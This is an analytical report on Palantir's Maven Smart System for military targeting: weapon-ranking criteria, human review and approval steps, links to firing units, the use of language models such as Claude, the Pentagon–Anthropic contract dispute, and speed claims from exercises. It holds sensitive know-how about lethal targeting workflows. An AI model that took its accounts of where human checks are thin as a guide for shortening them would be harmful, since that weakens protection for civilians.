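Once the launcher's card is waiting for a match, a tool labelled the AI Asset Tasking Recommender in Flecto's captions compares the available aircraft, vehicles and munitions. Stanley called this stage "course of action generation" and said the software automatically identifies the best asset for the target. According to CSIS, an algorithm proposes and ranks candidates, and a person chooses among them.

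The demonstration showed sliders for five criteria: time to target, distance, fuel, munitions and "AGM match". AGM probably stands for Attack Guidance Matrix, as it does in Palantir's documentation, rather than air-to-ground missile. The matrix is a table that a commander's staff draws up in advance to say when and how to attack each kind of target. A weapon that fits the table's instructions for missile launchers would score well on this criterion.

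The exact formula is unpublished and may be secret. Tools with sliders usually multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. A simplified example with two criteria, each scored from 0 to 1, shows why the sliders matter. A drone is close to the launcher but carries a weapon that the matrix ranks second, while a rocket battery is slower but has the preferred weapon.

| | Time to target | Matrix match | Total if time counts 70%, match 30% | Total if time counts 30%, match 70% |
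|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Rocket battery | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The drone ranks first when speed has the most weight, and the battery ranks first when the matrix does. Whoever sets the sliders therefore makes part of the choice before anyone has looked at this particular launcher. Flecto says commanders set them, though the caption doesn't establish whether a commander, a staff officer or Palantir's default settings would normally determine the weights.

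The five criteria don't include expected harm to civilians, though the software may account for it somewhere the demonstration didn't show, perhaps under "munitions". Judging by the captions, the software could rank a large bomb first because it would arrive soonest, even though the blast would reach the farmhouse. People would have to notice the problem and choose something else. They may also be able to keep the weapon and change the direction of attack, since the Arms Control Association reports that the courses of action cover both.

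In the conference demonstration, the top match was STRYKER1, an eight-wheeled Stryker armored vehicle with a .50-caliber machine gun that could reach the target in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The target was still named "Computer Vision Detection", which shows that the software will recommend a weapon for something that people have identified only as a computer detection.

Another setting, "Continuous Optimization On", apparently keeps the recommendations up to date as units move and burn fuel, which is useful if the drone has to return to base. But the top option could also change while an officer is reading about it, so we would want the software to hold the list still, or at least show a warning, before the officer confirms a choice.

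### The checks around the software

The launcher now has an entry, a priority and a proposed weapon. The military still has to establish that it is allowed to attack, and Stanley's two minutes included no lawyer, no civilian-harm estimate and no search of the no-strike list. People make these judgments, and most could do so without using MSS. The table lists each check and what public sources reveal about whether MSS records it.

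| Check | Who makes it | Publicly known record in MSS |
|---|---|---|
| Is the AI's label correct? | Analyst | Users validate labels in MSS, according to CSIS |
| Is the target what the unit thinks it is, and worth attacking? | Intelligence and operations staff | The Kentucky National Guard describes the check but doesn't place it in MSS |
| Is it a protected site? | Targeting staff | The map outlines no-strike places; no known log of the check |
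| Would the attack be lawful? | Military lawyer | None known |
| How many civilians might it harm? | Specialists in weapons effects | None known |
| Should we attack? | Commander or delegate | The chain of command can approve requests in the software, according to Probasco |

The classified system may hold records that are missing from the table. Palantir's public list of fields for a target has none specifically for legal review, a civilian-harm estimate or the approver's name, but a unit could attach the lawyer's opinion as a document, write it in the description or add a column to its board. Lawyers might also prefer to keep their advice in a separate system for confidentiality.

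It matters where the record is kept. If a lawyer objects in an email and the launcher's card doesn't change, the next officer to open the card could take the lack of a warning as agreement. A required field would prevent this, because the software could block the card from moving until someone filled it in. People might start filling it in out of habit, but investigators would at least know who had done so and when.

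The demonstration doesn't establish Watson's claim that MSS abolishes the principle that several people should check a decision. Stanley narrated every step himself, as a presenter would. In Probasco's account of the exercises, analysts, decision-makers and firing units have separate roles. Having everyone on one platform does make it technically easier to give one person several of these roles, but each command decides whether to do so.

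### Who can press approve?

Officials and Palantir agree that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement that CSET reproduces. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Neither statement specifies how senior this person is or what the approval screen contains.

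CSIS writes that once a user has selected an asset, "the user can order the strike". Taken literally, this would let whoever chose the weapon order the attack. Probasco describes the software sending a request up the chain of command for approval, which is closer to the military's normal practice. The two accounts are consistent if the user CSIS describes holds engagement authority, or is entering an order that a commander has already given aloud.

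Palantir's documentation describes an error message for people who try to create a target without permission, so the software can stop an unauthorized analyst, but it's less clear how much the military relies on it to do so. MSS Training Hub's *Concepts Guide TM40B Fires*, an unverified document from a website that doesn't appear to be official, states that changes to the high-priority list need the approval of the senior fire support officer and that changes to engagement authority need a commander's. It says these limits exist "through access controls and through command climate", which roughly means that people know what their commander expects of them. The document is weak evidence because its origin is doubtful, but if it is accurate, the software enforces some of the limits and the rest depend on discipline.

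Suppose a colonel holds the authority to approve our launcher as a target. She reads the entry, hears from the lawyer and approves the rocket battery. She could also have refused, asked for a smaller weapon or told the staff to watch the launcher until it left the farm, and nothing that Stanley showed would have prevented those choices. How closely someone in her position looks before approving depends much more on her time and workload than on the buttons.

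### How the order reaches a firing unit

MSS doesn't fire anything itself. For the Army's artillery, the order goes to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), the software that turns a target into a fire mission, which tells a particular unit what to fire, how much and where. The Kentucky National Guard reports that once staff have confirmed the information from AI-assisted analysis, they can pass it to AFATDS to generate fire missions. Its brigade used Maven to send digital information from the Air Force's headquarters for the Middle East to artillery controllers in Jordan.

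According to MeriTalk (2024), General John Cogbill, then with the 18th Airborne Corps, said in an August 2024 conference speech that his corps used MSS to find potential targets with AI and "digitally pass those targets to a shooter". The Department of War (the Pentagon) reported that soldiers in a later Scarlet Dragon exercise received targeting data through MSS while they practiced loading a HIMARS truck-mounted rocket launcher onto a transport plane and deploying it.

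A mission can pass through several more programs between the target list and the rocket launcher. In May 2025, soldiers at Fort Bragg sent a mission from a joint targeting suite through AFATDS to a new program called the Artillery Execution Suite, and from there to a HIMARS, which carried out a dry run without firing, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread*. The article doesn't mention MSS, so it doesn't prove how MSS connects to a launcher, but it gives a good idea of the steps that remain after an officer clicks to approve a target.

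A rocket crew receiving the mission can check that the instructions make sense, that they have the right ammunition and that nothing friendly is in the way. They are miles from the farm and can't see the vehicle, so they can't tell that it is a cement mixer.

Aircraft and ships instead receive targets over tactical data links. The best known is Link 16, an encrypted radio network that the forces of NATO countries use to exchange positions and target information in a standard format. Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, relays a Palantir representative's example in which the company's software sent a Link 16 message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to release the missile to confirm the attack.

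Palantir offered this as an example of an automated strike "that works". Rozouvan understands that parts of the platform can be automated so that a person approves the target and the software connects everything from the sensor to the weapon. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defense lead, told her that a human stays in the loop and that the military decides how far to automate, within the law. Some European militaries are further along with automation than others. This concerns the platform in general rather than MSS.

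A pilot is better placed than a rocket crew to catch a mistake, since an aircraft may have a camera that can show the farm. But if the message has already loaded the coordinates, the pilot is confirming a decision that others made, probably in minutes, and may know nothing about the doubts raised along the way. It would help if the pilot could see the reasoning as well as the coordinates, but it is unknown whether the MSS links carry any of it.

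### Did one system replace eight or nine?

Stanley said that staff used to do all of this "in about eight or nine systems", and that the process took hours. The claim is plausible. Pirate Wires' *How the Military Is Using Palantir* says the military's processes also involved whiteboards, PowerPoint, pieces of paper, chat and email. In September, Defense One quoted Stanley as saying that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. These sound like rough counts, and neither account lists the systems that staff no longer use.

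AFATDS is still in use. *TM 40B Fires*, from the same unverified MSS Training Hub site, describes MSS as a layer for combining and displaying data and states that AFATDS and similar programs remain authoritative for carrying out fire missions. This is consistent with the official accounts, in which people pass information to AFATDS.

The Army's Field Artillery Professional Bulletin says an older targeting program, JADOCS, is also still in use, with retirement planned for fiscal 2028. It says the volume of AFATDS data routinely crashes the program's servers. Stanley's claim is therefore most accurate as a description of what an operator sees. Operators now use one screen instead of several to find a target, choose a weapon and give the order, but older software still does some of the work behind it.

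Because nobody retypes the launcher's coordinate along the way, a wrong coordinate can pass from the entry to the weapon without anyone having to read it.

### After the strike

Once the rockets have landed, the launcher's card moves to "pending BDA" and analysts look at new imagery to assess the damage. CSIS confirms that users can monitor a strike's effects in MSS, and Probasco reports that the software can store the damage assessments. AFATDS logs what each battery fires, and planners at the 18th Airborne Corps have proposed feeding those logs into MSS to track supplies, according to the U.S. Army's *From Reactive to Proactive*.

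Flecto's caption of the final screen lists three results: the target was destroyed, it was functionally destroyed, and there was no collateral damage. The first describes the target's physical state, and the second means that it can no longer do its job. A launcher could be functionally destroyed but still in one piece if the rockets wrecked its electronics. Each result has the figure ">95%" beside it, which is probably the assessor's level of confidence. It is unclear from the caption whether a person or a model supplied the figure.

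Flecto's account of the demonstration mentions bystanders only in the phrase "no collateral damage", which comes after the weapon has hit. This is also the hardest of the three results to judge from the air, because a camera can show that the farmhouse is standing but can't easily show who was in the yard or whether glass hurt anyone inside.

None of the three results shows whether the vehicle was a launcher. An analyst could truthfully have entered all three even if the rockets had hit only a cement mixer, and the card would have moved to "complete".

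## What do language models add to the workflow?

In MSS, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem to deal mostly with the written material around a target, such as intelligence reports, lists of past detections and the brief that goes to a commander. They learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets them answer questions, summarize reports and write drafts. None of the steps that took the launcher from a yellow box to "complete" strictly required a language model. A vision model found the vehicle, and a scoring formula could have picked the rocket battery.

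US officials say Maven processes about six million pages of text a day, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, which relays a Defense News report. Someone who read a page every two minutes for eight hours would finish 240, so reading everything would take 25,000 people. The officials didn't specify how much of the text goes through a language model, and "processing" a page could just mean indexing it for search.

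### How the models get into MSS

Palantir doesn't make AI models, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS News (*Transcript*, 2026). Palantir connects other companies' models to its customers' data through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). According to CSIS, MSS uses language models through AIP.

In software of this type, an analyst normally types a question, such as "What do we know about the vehicle beside the farm?" The software searches for relevant records, perhaps the launcher's entry in the ontology and two reports that mention the farm, and sends them to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer based on those records and its training. It can also request another search or start an action if someone has given it the tools.

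MSS may differ in detail, but any system built this way has the same weakness. If the search misses a third report that identifies the vehicle as a cement mixer, the model will answer without it, and the answer may be worded just as confidently.

MSS runs on classified networks, where few language models are available, whereas AIP's commercial customers can choose among many. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was the first leading AI developer to put its models on such networks, through a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024. According to CSIS, MSS's language functions still ran on Claude in the spring of 2026.

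### The four named tools

Palantir's unpublished documents, as CSIS quotes them, name four tools that use language models. The quotations are short, so the examples below are illustrative.

**Maven Threads** lets users upload documents and run "ad hoc analyses" on them. An analyst might upload a dozen reports about the valley and ask when anyone first saw the launcher. Because the analyst knows which documents were uploaded, the answer is easier to check than one drawn from all of MSS.

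Maven Agent Studio gives assistants "enterprise-specific information and tools". A targeting cell might have an assistant that knows the commander's priorities and can search the target list. It matters whether such an assistant can also change the list. Palantir's general software can let outside programs file draft targets, but CSIS doesn't report whether Agent Studio assistants in MSS can do so.

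**Maven Logic** lets users build, test and release functions that use language models, without writing code. A staff officer could make a function that extracts the place, the date and any equipment mentioned from every incoming report. But a badly worded instruction would affect thousands of reports, and a misread date is much harder to spot in a table than beside the original report.

Palantir calls the feature for sharing with allies **Machine-Assisted Disclosure**. CSIS quotes a reference to an "LLM-powered policy library" (LLM means large language model), which presumably lets staff ask what the rules allow. It isn't clear whether a language model helps decide what can be released or whether only fixed rules and people do.

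### Documented functions and reported ones

We can be fairly confident that MSS users can ask questions about documents in ordinary language, because Palantir's documentation covers this. A Palantir blog post from March 2026 describes similar uses with detections. In one example, users could ask an AIP assistant about another company's detections once MSS had imported them. In another, an assistant used detections from drone sensors to recommend next steps.

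The evidence that language models can summarize detections over time comes from Sean Batir, NGA's chief technology officer for Maven until 2025, who told Manson that they can process thousands of detections and find patterns in them. A vision model that examines each picture separately might mark the launcher on four nights, and a language model could find that all four were Tuesdays. But the language model inherits the vision model's mistakes. If the launcher is really a cement mixer that a builder parks there every Tuesday, the pattern makes the wrong label look more convincing.

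Batir also said that the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield and received several possible plans, but CSIS notes that the demonstration illustrated planned capabilities. Batir's account deserves more weight than the demonstration because he is a named insider. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster.

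The claim that language models suggest targets has weaker support. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, an October 2026 BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites unnamed sources who described staff feeding satellite and drone data from Maven into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Another source, who had seen a Palantir demonstration, said officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

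"Identifying" a target could mean that the model picked a place out of a written report, sorted through detections from a vision model, or examined the image itself, as many recent language models can. The BBC's sources don't distinguish between these very different jobs.

The role of language models in ranking targets is even less clear. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritizing targets in Iran, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. But Maven can rank targets without a language model, since Palantir's Target Workbench can compare each entry with the commander's priority list. Claude may also have suggested or ranked targets, because the tools seem capable of it, but public evidence doesn't show how often it did so or what staff did with its suggestions.

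### Checking a sentence is harder than checking a box

An analyst who doubts the yellow box can look at the pixels inside it, though the picture may be too blurred to settle the question.

Suppose a language model writes: "The launcher beside the farm belongs to the missile unit in the next valley, has moved twice this week and will probably leave before dawn." To check this, a reviewer needs the picture of the launcher, perhaps an intercepted signal to identify the unit, and at least two earlier pictures to show the movements. No document can confirm the prediction that the launcher will leave before dawn, so the reviewer would have to judge whether the other evidence supports it.

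Reviewers also need to read each source carefully, because it may exist but not support the sentence that cites it. The model may also have left something out, and there is no link to show reviewers what is missing.

A rough calculation shows how this adds up. Imagine a one-page brief with 20 factual statements, each with a 98 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole page is right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 67 percent. So one brief in three would contain a mistake, even though the model is rarely wrong about any single fact. Checking every statement at two minutes each would take 40 minutes, probably longer than writing the page by hand would have taken someone who already knew the case. (The 98 percent is an assumption, since the error rate in MSS isn't public.)

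The software could reduce this work by linking each statement to the passage it came from, labeling inferences and listing the databases it searched. MSS is in a good position to do this because its ontology already connects objects to their supporting records, but it is not publicly known whether it does. CSIS's account of the four tools doesn't mention citations, though it is a summary and might well have left them out. Palantir's target entries have room for an algorithm's name and its written reasons, which are not the same as links to the evidence.

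The links would also have to stay with the text as it moves up the chain of command. If an analyst pastes the model's text into a one-page brief, the commander may get the conclusion without the sources.

A language model can cite a source accurately and still be wrong if the source is wrong. Before the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, an analyst had reportedly noticed as early as 2019 that the site was changing, but recorded this in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon investigation. A language model that read only the main database could have correctly cited a record that called the school a military site. One with access to both systems might have caught the contradiction, which is probably the best argument for using these models in targeting.

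Palantir seems to be trying something like this. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports Sankar's statement that the company has added AI agents to check a step of the process that Palantir doesn't manage. The article doesn't specify the step. The agents would add much more protection if they consulted different records from those used to produce the target.

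### "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence

In September 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, using language models.

A fully machine-generated report could be a standard message filled in by software, such as "two launchers at this coordinate at 06:00", or three pages written by a model on what the enemy intends to do next. The standard message is easy to check against a picture, but the three pages would have all the problems described above. "Machine-generated" also leaves open whether a person reviewed the report before it went out.

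There is no public confirmation that NGA met the date. The BBC described officials using AI to compile briefs, but people were still putting those briefs together, so its account doesn't settle the matter. There are reasons to suspect a delay. Whitworth left in November 2025, and in March 2026 Feinberg ordered NGA to hand over the administration of MSS. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June itself the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on its classified systems. But none of this would have prevented NGA from sending out a simple automated report on time.

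### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was replacing Claude because of a contract disagreement. In renegotiating a July 2025 agreement, it asked Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and to remove two restrictions that the Pentagon had previously accepted, according to CSIS. The restrictions covered mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused.

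On February 27, 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. He issued the formal determination on March 3, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The designation requires contractors such as Palantir to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon.

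The Pentagon worried that a supplier could stop its software from doing something the department considered lawful and necessary. Anthropic called the designation "unprecedented and unlawful" and argued that the government was retaliating against it. The restrictions evidently hadn't kept Claude out of MSS, where people formally approve each target, so the dispute was mainly about what the Pentagon might want to do later or elsewhere. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) places one operation at the center of the dispute, the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the article, administration officials blamed Claude's safeguards for endangering the mission, while Anthropic executives accused the Pentagon of breaking the company's usage rules.

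Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California sided with the company against the administration's broader restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build limits into Claude that blocked work the department had contracted for. The majority also had "no quarrel" with the California decision, because the law before them didn't require a bad motive on Anthropic's part.

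Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards. A Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

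### Which models supported the strikes on Iran, and which are in use now?

Most of the evidence on the Iran strikes points to Claude as the language model used. Several former officials and contractors told the BBC that Claude was embedded in MSS and that the military used it in operations against Iran. CSIS cites reporting that the Pentagon used Claude through MSS in the war. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said he didn't know what role Claude played in the Minab strike. That isn't a denial that the military used Claude in the war.

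The strikes probably relied mainly on Claude rather than xAI's Grok, because the Pentagon was still testing xAI's models as replacements for Claude in June, more than three months after the war began. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, also said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI on its classified systems. Grok may still have had a smaller role, since the BBC's sources mentioned "other large language models" alongside Claude without naming them.

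Hegseth's deadline passed in late August, but people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the last week of September or shortly after. On October 5 the Pentagon announced that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

Reports disagree about which models replaced Anthropic's in Maven. Il Foglio wrote in late September that OpenAI had taken Anthropic's place. According to Clubic, Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers because its trained parameters are public. His list is more recent and comes from the company that integrates the models. But in Clubic's account, he was describing the models the department relies on, and they may not all run inside MSS. The Pentagon also offers OpenAI, xAI and Google models on GenAI.mil, a separate portal for its staff,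 according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, but a model's availability there doesn't show whether MSS uses it.

Sankar also said that the switch had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at CSET, told the BBC that the months it took to remove Claude showed that such models "are not just plug and play". Both could be right if Palantir did the hard work while Claude was still running. But operations can continue smoothly while the answers get slightly worse. A Maven Logic function tested with Claude may misread dates or drop a qualification when another model runs it, so each function needs testing again. Analysts who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong also have to learn where its replacement does.

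## What have exercises shown about speed and staffing?

The Army tests new versions of MSS with the soldiers who will use them, mostly in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. The 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises around the world, has run the series from Fort Bragg, North Carolina, since 2020. Most public figures on how fast people can work with MSS, and how few people are needed, come from this one corps.

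### Ninety days at a time

Scarlet Dragon began as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the XVIII Airborne Corps's headquarters, according to the Department of War. DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023) reports that the corps decided it needed better data after nine busy months of deployments.

Developers worked in 90-day cycles, which the corps timed to fit its exercises. In each cycle they built a feature, tested it, collected feedback and put it into use. For example, if soldiers complained in one exercise that sending the launcher's coordinate to a rocket battery took too long, engineers would change the link and the soldiers would try it again at the next exercise. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps's AI fires officer ("fires" is the military term for artillery, missiles and bombs), set goals for the developers instead of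 fixed requirements, according to Probasco.

The soldiers started with simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Sometimes several companies got the same task so that the corps could compare the results. At various times the program had two interface developers, two cloud providers and several suppliers of vision algorithms competing in this way.

Engineers from the companies sat beside the soldiers during exercises, taught them the software and noted what annoyed them, as Probasco's team saw in June 2023. Soldiers at first doubted that AI would be useful for artillery. Later, operators who noticed an algorithm becoming less accurate switched it off, which is a good sign because they evidently felt free to distrust it.

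This way of working probably explains why users like MSS, and it affects how we should read the figures. General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged the team by how efficient targeting became, not by software milestones. Developers and officers therefore most needed to improve speed, and Probasco doesn't describe an equivalent goal for errors. The soldiers also had the software's developers in the room, and a night shift at another headquarters may not.

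### From one tank to drone swarms

By October 2021, other services and combatant commands were connecting their own software and hardware to MSS during Scarlet Dragon. The early 2023 exercise included live fire in Utah, and a B-52 bomber dropped live bombs on a training target, according to the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin. In the U.S. Army's *Data-centric exercise showcases joint capabilities, lethality*, Matthew Ping, an Air Force sergeant who works with ground troops, said the Army found targets with the software and passed them to his team, which passed them on to the aircraft. People therefore still relayed at least some of these targets.

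In December 2025 the corps tested a single data layer meant to connect sensors, weapons and decision-makers across the services, according to BizFayetteville (2025).

In the next exercise, in the week of March 30, 2026, the corps brought in commercial data and planned for more than 14 days of combat, according to Breaking Defense's *Army's Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026). Major Brandon Rose said that the corps had found several problems in moving data to and from TITAN, the Army's new ground station for intelligence. He also said that logistics reports can be 18 to 24 hours old, and inaccurate, by the time they reach the corps. MSS uses fuel and ammunition data when it recommends a weapon, so a recommendation that appears in seconds may be based on ammunition counts that are a day old.

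The most recent exercise, Scarlet Dragon 26.3, ran from September 8 to 17, 2026. Biesecker's *Scarlet Dragon 26.3* reports that it focused on detecting drones, including swarms, so that small units could defend themselves. The corps had tested individual sensors against fast, low-flying drones in August, according to the U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners*. The aim was still to shorten the time between detecting a threat and acting on it, according to Defense Daily's *Army Corps Assessing Sensors, Software, C2 For C-UAS In Latest Scarlet Dragon*, and the corps also wanted to give commanders a better air picture.

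In *Col. Rob Kinney, Chief of Fires, XVIII Airborne Corps, Discusses Scarlet Dragon*, Kinney told Biesecker that the corps was working with companies to fill gaps in its defenses. The corps plans two more exercises in 2027, which will add attacks on launchers before they fire and defenses against ballistic missiles. Defending a unit from a drone involves a very different decision from approving an attack on a parked launcher, so times from exercise 26.3 wouldn't be comparable with earlier ones.

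### Exercises beyond the corps

The Pentagon also runs the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), which Northern Command started and CDAO revived in 2023. They test whether headquarters in different parts of the world can plan from the same data, with MSS among the tools. GIDE is therefore more useful for learning whether two commanders who want the same bombers are looking at the same facts than for timing an attack on one launcher, and none of the well-known speed figures comes from it.

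NATO bought its own version of MSS in March 2025. Its Joint Warfare Centre, which trains headquarters staff, reported that summer that the alliance had used it in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence in May and planned broader use in 2026. In October 2025, MSS was the main platform for Steadfast Duel, which NATO describes as its largest computer-assisted command post exercise. In such an exercise, staff do their real jobs while computers simulate the forces, so it can show whether officers from many countries can share one system. NATO hasn't published how long its staff took to process a target in 2025, and no such figure has appeared from its 2026 exercises.

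Manson counts 141 exercises and experiments involving Maven between 2023 and 2025. But few numbers from them have become public, and most of those trace back to a handful of people.

### From 743 minutes to under one

The 2020 tank exercise was probably the corps's first live test. A Marine missile unit hit an inflatable tank in the open after the software found it in a commercial satellite image. General Cogbill said in August 2024 that this first "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours, and that the corps could now do it in under one minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

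Cogbill's definition of a pass isn't public, so we can't tell whether the 743 minutes and the one minute cover the same steps. The time depends on when the clock starts. Suppose an analyst confirms the launcher beside the farm at 10:00, the colonel approves the attack at 10:25, and the rocket battery has the mission 50 seconds later. The pass took 50 seconds if the clock starts at the colonel's approval, almost 26 minutes if it starts at the analyst's confirmation, and longer still if it starts when the satellite took the picture. It is also unclear whether "under one minute" is a typical time or the best one.

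Most of the 743 minutes were probably spent waiting. A commercial image usually starts on an unclassified network and a missile unit takes its orders on a secret one, so someone has to transfer the data. The corps was still working on this in 2026, when Sean Benson, its senior technical officer for imagery, described trying different pathways between networks until the team found the most reliable one. Removing this kind of wait matters because a launcher can go a long way in 12 hours. But the decision to attack didn't necessarily become 743 times faster, and a one-minute pass almost certainly leaves out the lawyer's review and the estimate of civilian harm.

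### Eighty targets an hour

A senior targeting officer told Manson for a February 2024 Bloomberg article that, by his own estimate, he could decide on about 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it.

At 30 targets an hour, each target takes two minutes. At 80 an hour, each takes 45 seconds, so MSS would save 75 seconds per target. Someone who reads four words a second could read 180 words in 45 seconds, but would have no time left to look at the picture. Forty-five seconds is probably enough if the picture is clear and others have already vetted the target, but it isn't enough to open three intelligence reports and compare them.

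The officer may sensibly spend less than the average time on easy targets and more on hard ones. If 70 of the 80 targets are easy and take 20 seconds each, he has 2,200 seconds left for the other ten, or nearly four minutes each. This works only if he can tell which ones are hard, and a cement mixer with a high-confidence label and a high priority may well look easy.

We also don't know how many of the 80 he would reject. According to GZERO Media, Manson has described an Army artillery targeter, possibly the same person, who started out skeptical and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little information about why the machine had flagged each object. An officer who accepts nearly everything will be faster than one who stops to question the detections.

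### Thousands a day

In the third and largest set of figures, Manson reports that Maven's computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to about 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. According to CSIS, the fivefold figure for language models came from an unnamed NGA official, who said it was on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The official may well be right, but has an obvious interest in reporting large gains.

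"Process" here could mean that the software marked an object, that an analyst confirmed it, or that a commander approved an attack. It is also unclear whether the figures cover one headquarters or the whole military, and whether anyone had processed 5,000 targets in a day or had only worked out that it was possible.

The daily figures also don't fit the officer's estimate, if both measure the same thing. At 30 targets an hour without Maven, he would get through 100 in three hours and 20 minutes, so a headquarters with a few officers like him could have handled far more than 100 a day before MSS existed. Most likely, his 30 an hour covers only the last look at targets that others had found and prepared, while the daily figure covers the whole process, including the finding and vetting that took most of the time. If so, MSS made the earlier steps at least ten times faster and the decision less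 than three times faster. These gains apply to different steps, so they can't be multiplied together.

### The goal of a thousand decisions an hour

Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to go much further, with firing units making 1,000 "high-quality" decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. This is a goal rather than a result, although the Army Times headline presented it as something the system "may allow" small teams to do.

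The table converts all these rates into time. The second column shows the time if one person decides everything without a break, and the third shows it if 20 people, all on duty throughout, share the work equally. Both columns use a 24-hour day for the daily rates.

| Rate | Time per target, one decider | Staff time per target, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 a day | More than 14 minutes | More than 4.8 hours |
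| 30 an hour | 2 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 80 an hour | 45 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 5 minutes 46 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

No single person could seriously consider a target in 3.6 seconds. Everyone involved has to share the 72 seconds of staff time, so if an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each look at the launcher, they have 24 seconds apiece. If the one colonel who holds engagement authority must approve every attack, she has only 3.6 seconds for each, regardless of how many people work for her.

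At the officer's 45 seconds per target, making 1,000 decisions in an hour would take 12.5 people doing nothing else. A 20-person cell would then have seven or eight people left for all its other work, so reaching the goal requires more people making decisions, faster decisions or less work around each decision.

Many dismissals should be quick, which would leave more time for the other decisions. If 900 of the 1,000 objects are obviously irrelevant and take one second each, a single decider has 27 seconds for each of the other 100. But then the software might as well filter out those 900, which again raises the question of how often it would discard a real launcher. The colonel could also approve targets in groups, or approve a rule such as "any launcher in this valley". That would make 1,000 an hour feasible, but she would no longer look at each target.

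### Twenty people in place of 2,000

Probasco reports that the corps, using MSS, matched the performance of the U.S. time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in American military history. The corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell, compared with more than 2,000 staff for the 2003 cell.

CSIS, Army Times and Federal News Network all rely on Probasco's study for the comparison. CSIS dates the result to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Army Times wrote that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload" as the 2003 cell, and Federal News Network's *Scarlet Dragon exercises, Maven Smart System paving the way for AI adoption* repeated Probasco's wording.

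Her own evidence came largely from the corps. Her project operated under an agreement between CSET, the corps and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and the corps gave the team data from MSS and access to training events. That is better than relying on interviews alone, but she doesn't publish the data or define "performance". It could mean the number of targets in a day, the minutes each one took or the share that crews hit, and the 20 people might match the 2003 cell on one of these measures and fall far behind on another.

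The two headcounts may also cover different groups. The 20 people were in the cell itself. The phrase about the earlier cell having "benefitted from" its 2,000 staff suggests that many of them were elsewhere, feeding it information. People outside the room support MSS as well, including satellite operators, the workers who label training images and the engineers at its many contractors. If the corps's cell depended on 180 such people, the advantage would shrink from a hundredfold to tenfold. (The 180 is made up, because nobody has published a count.)

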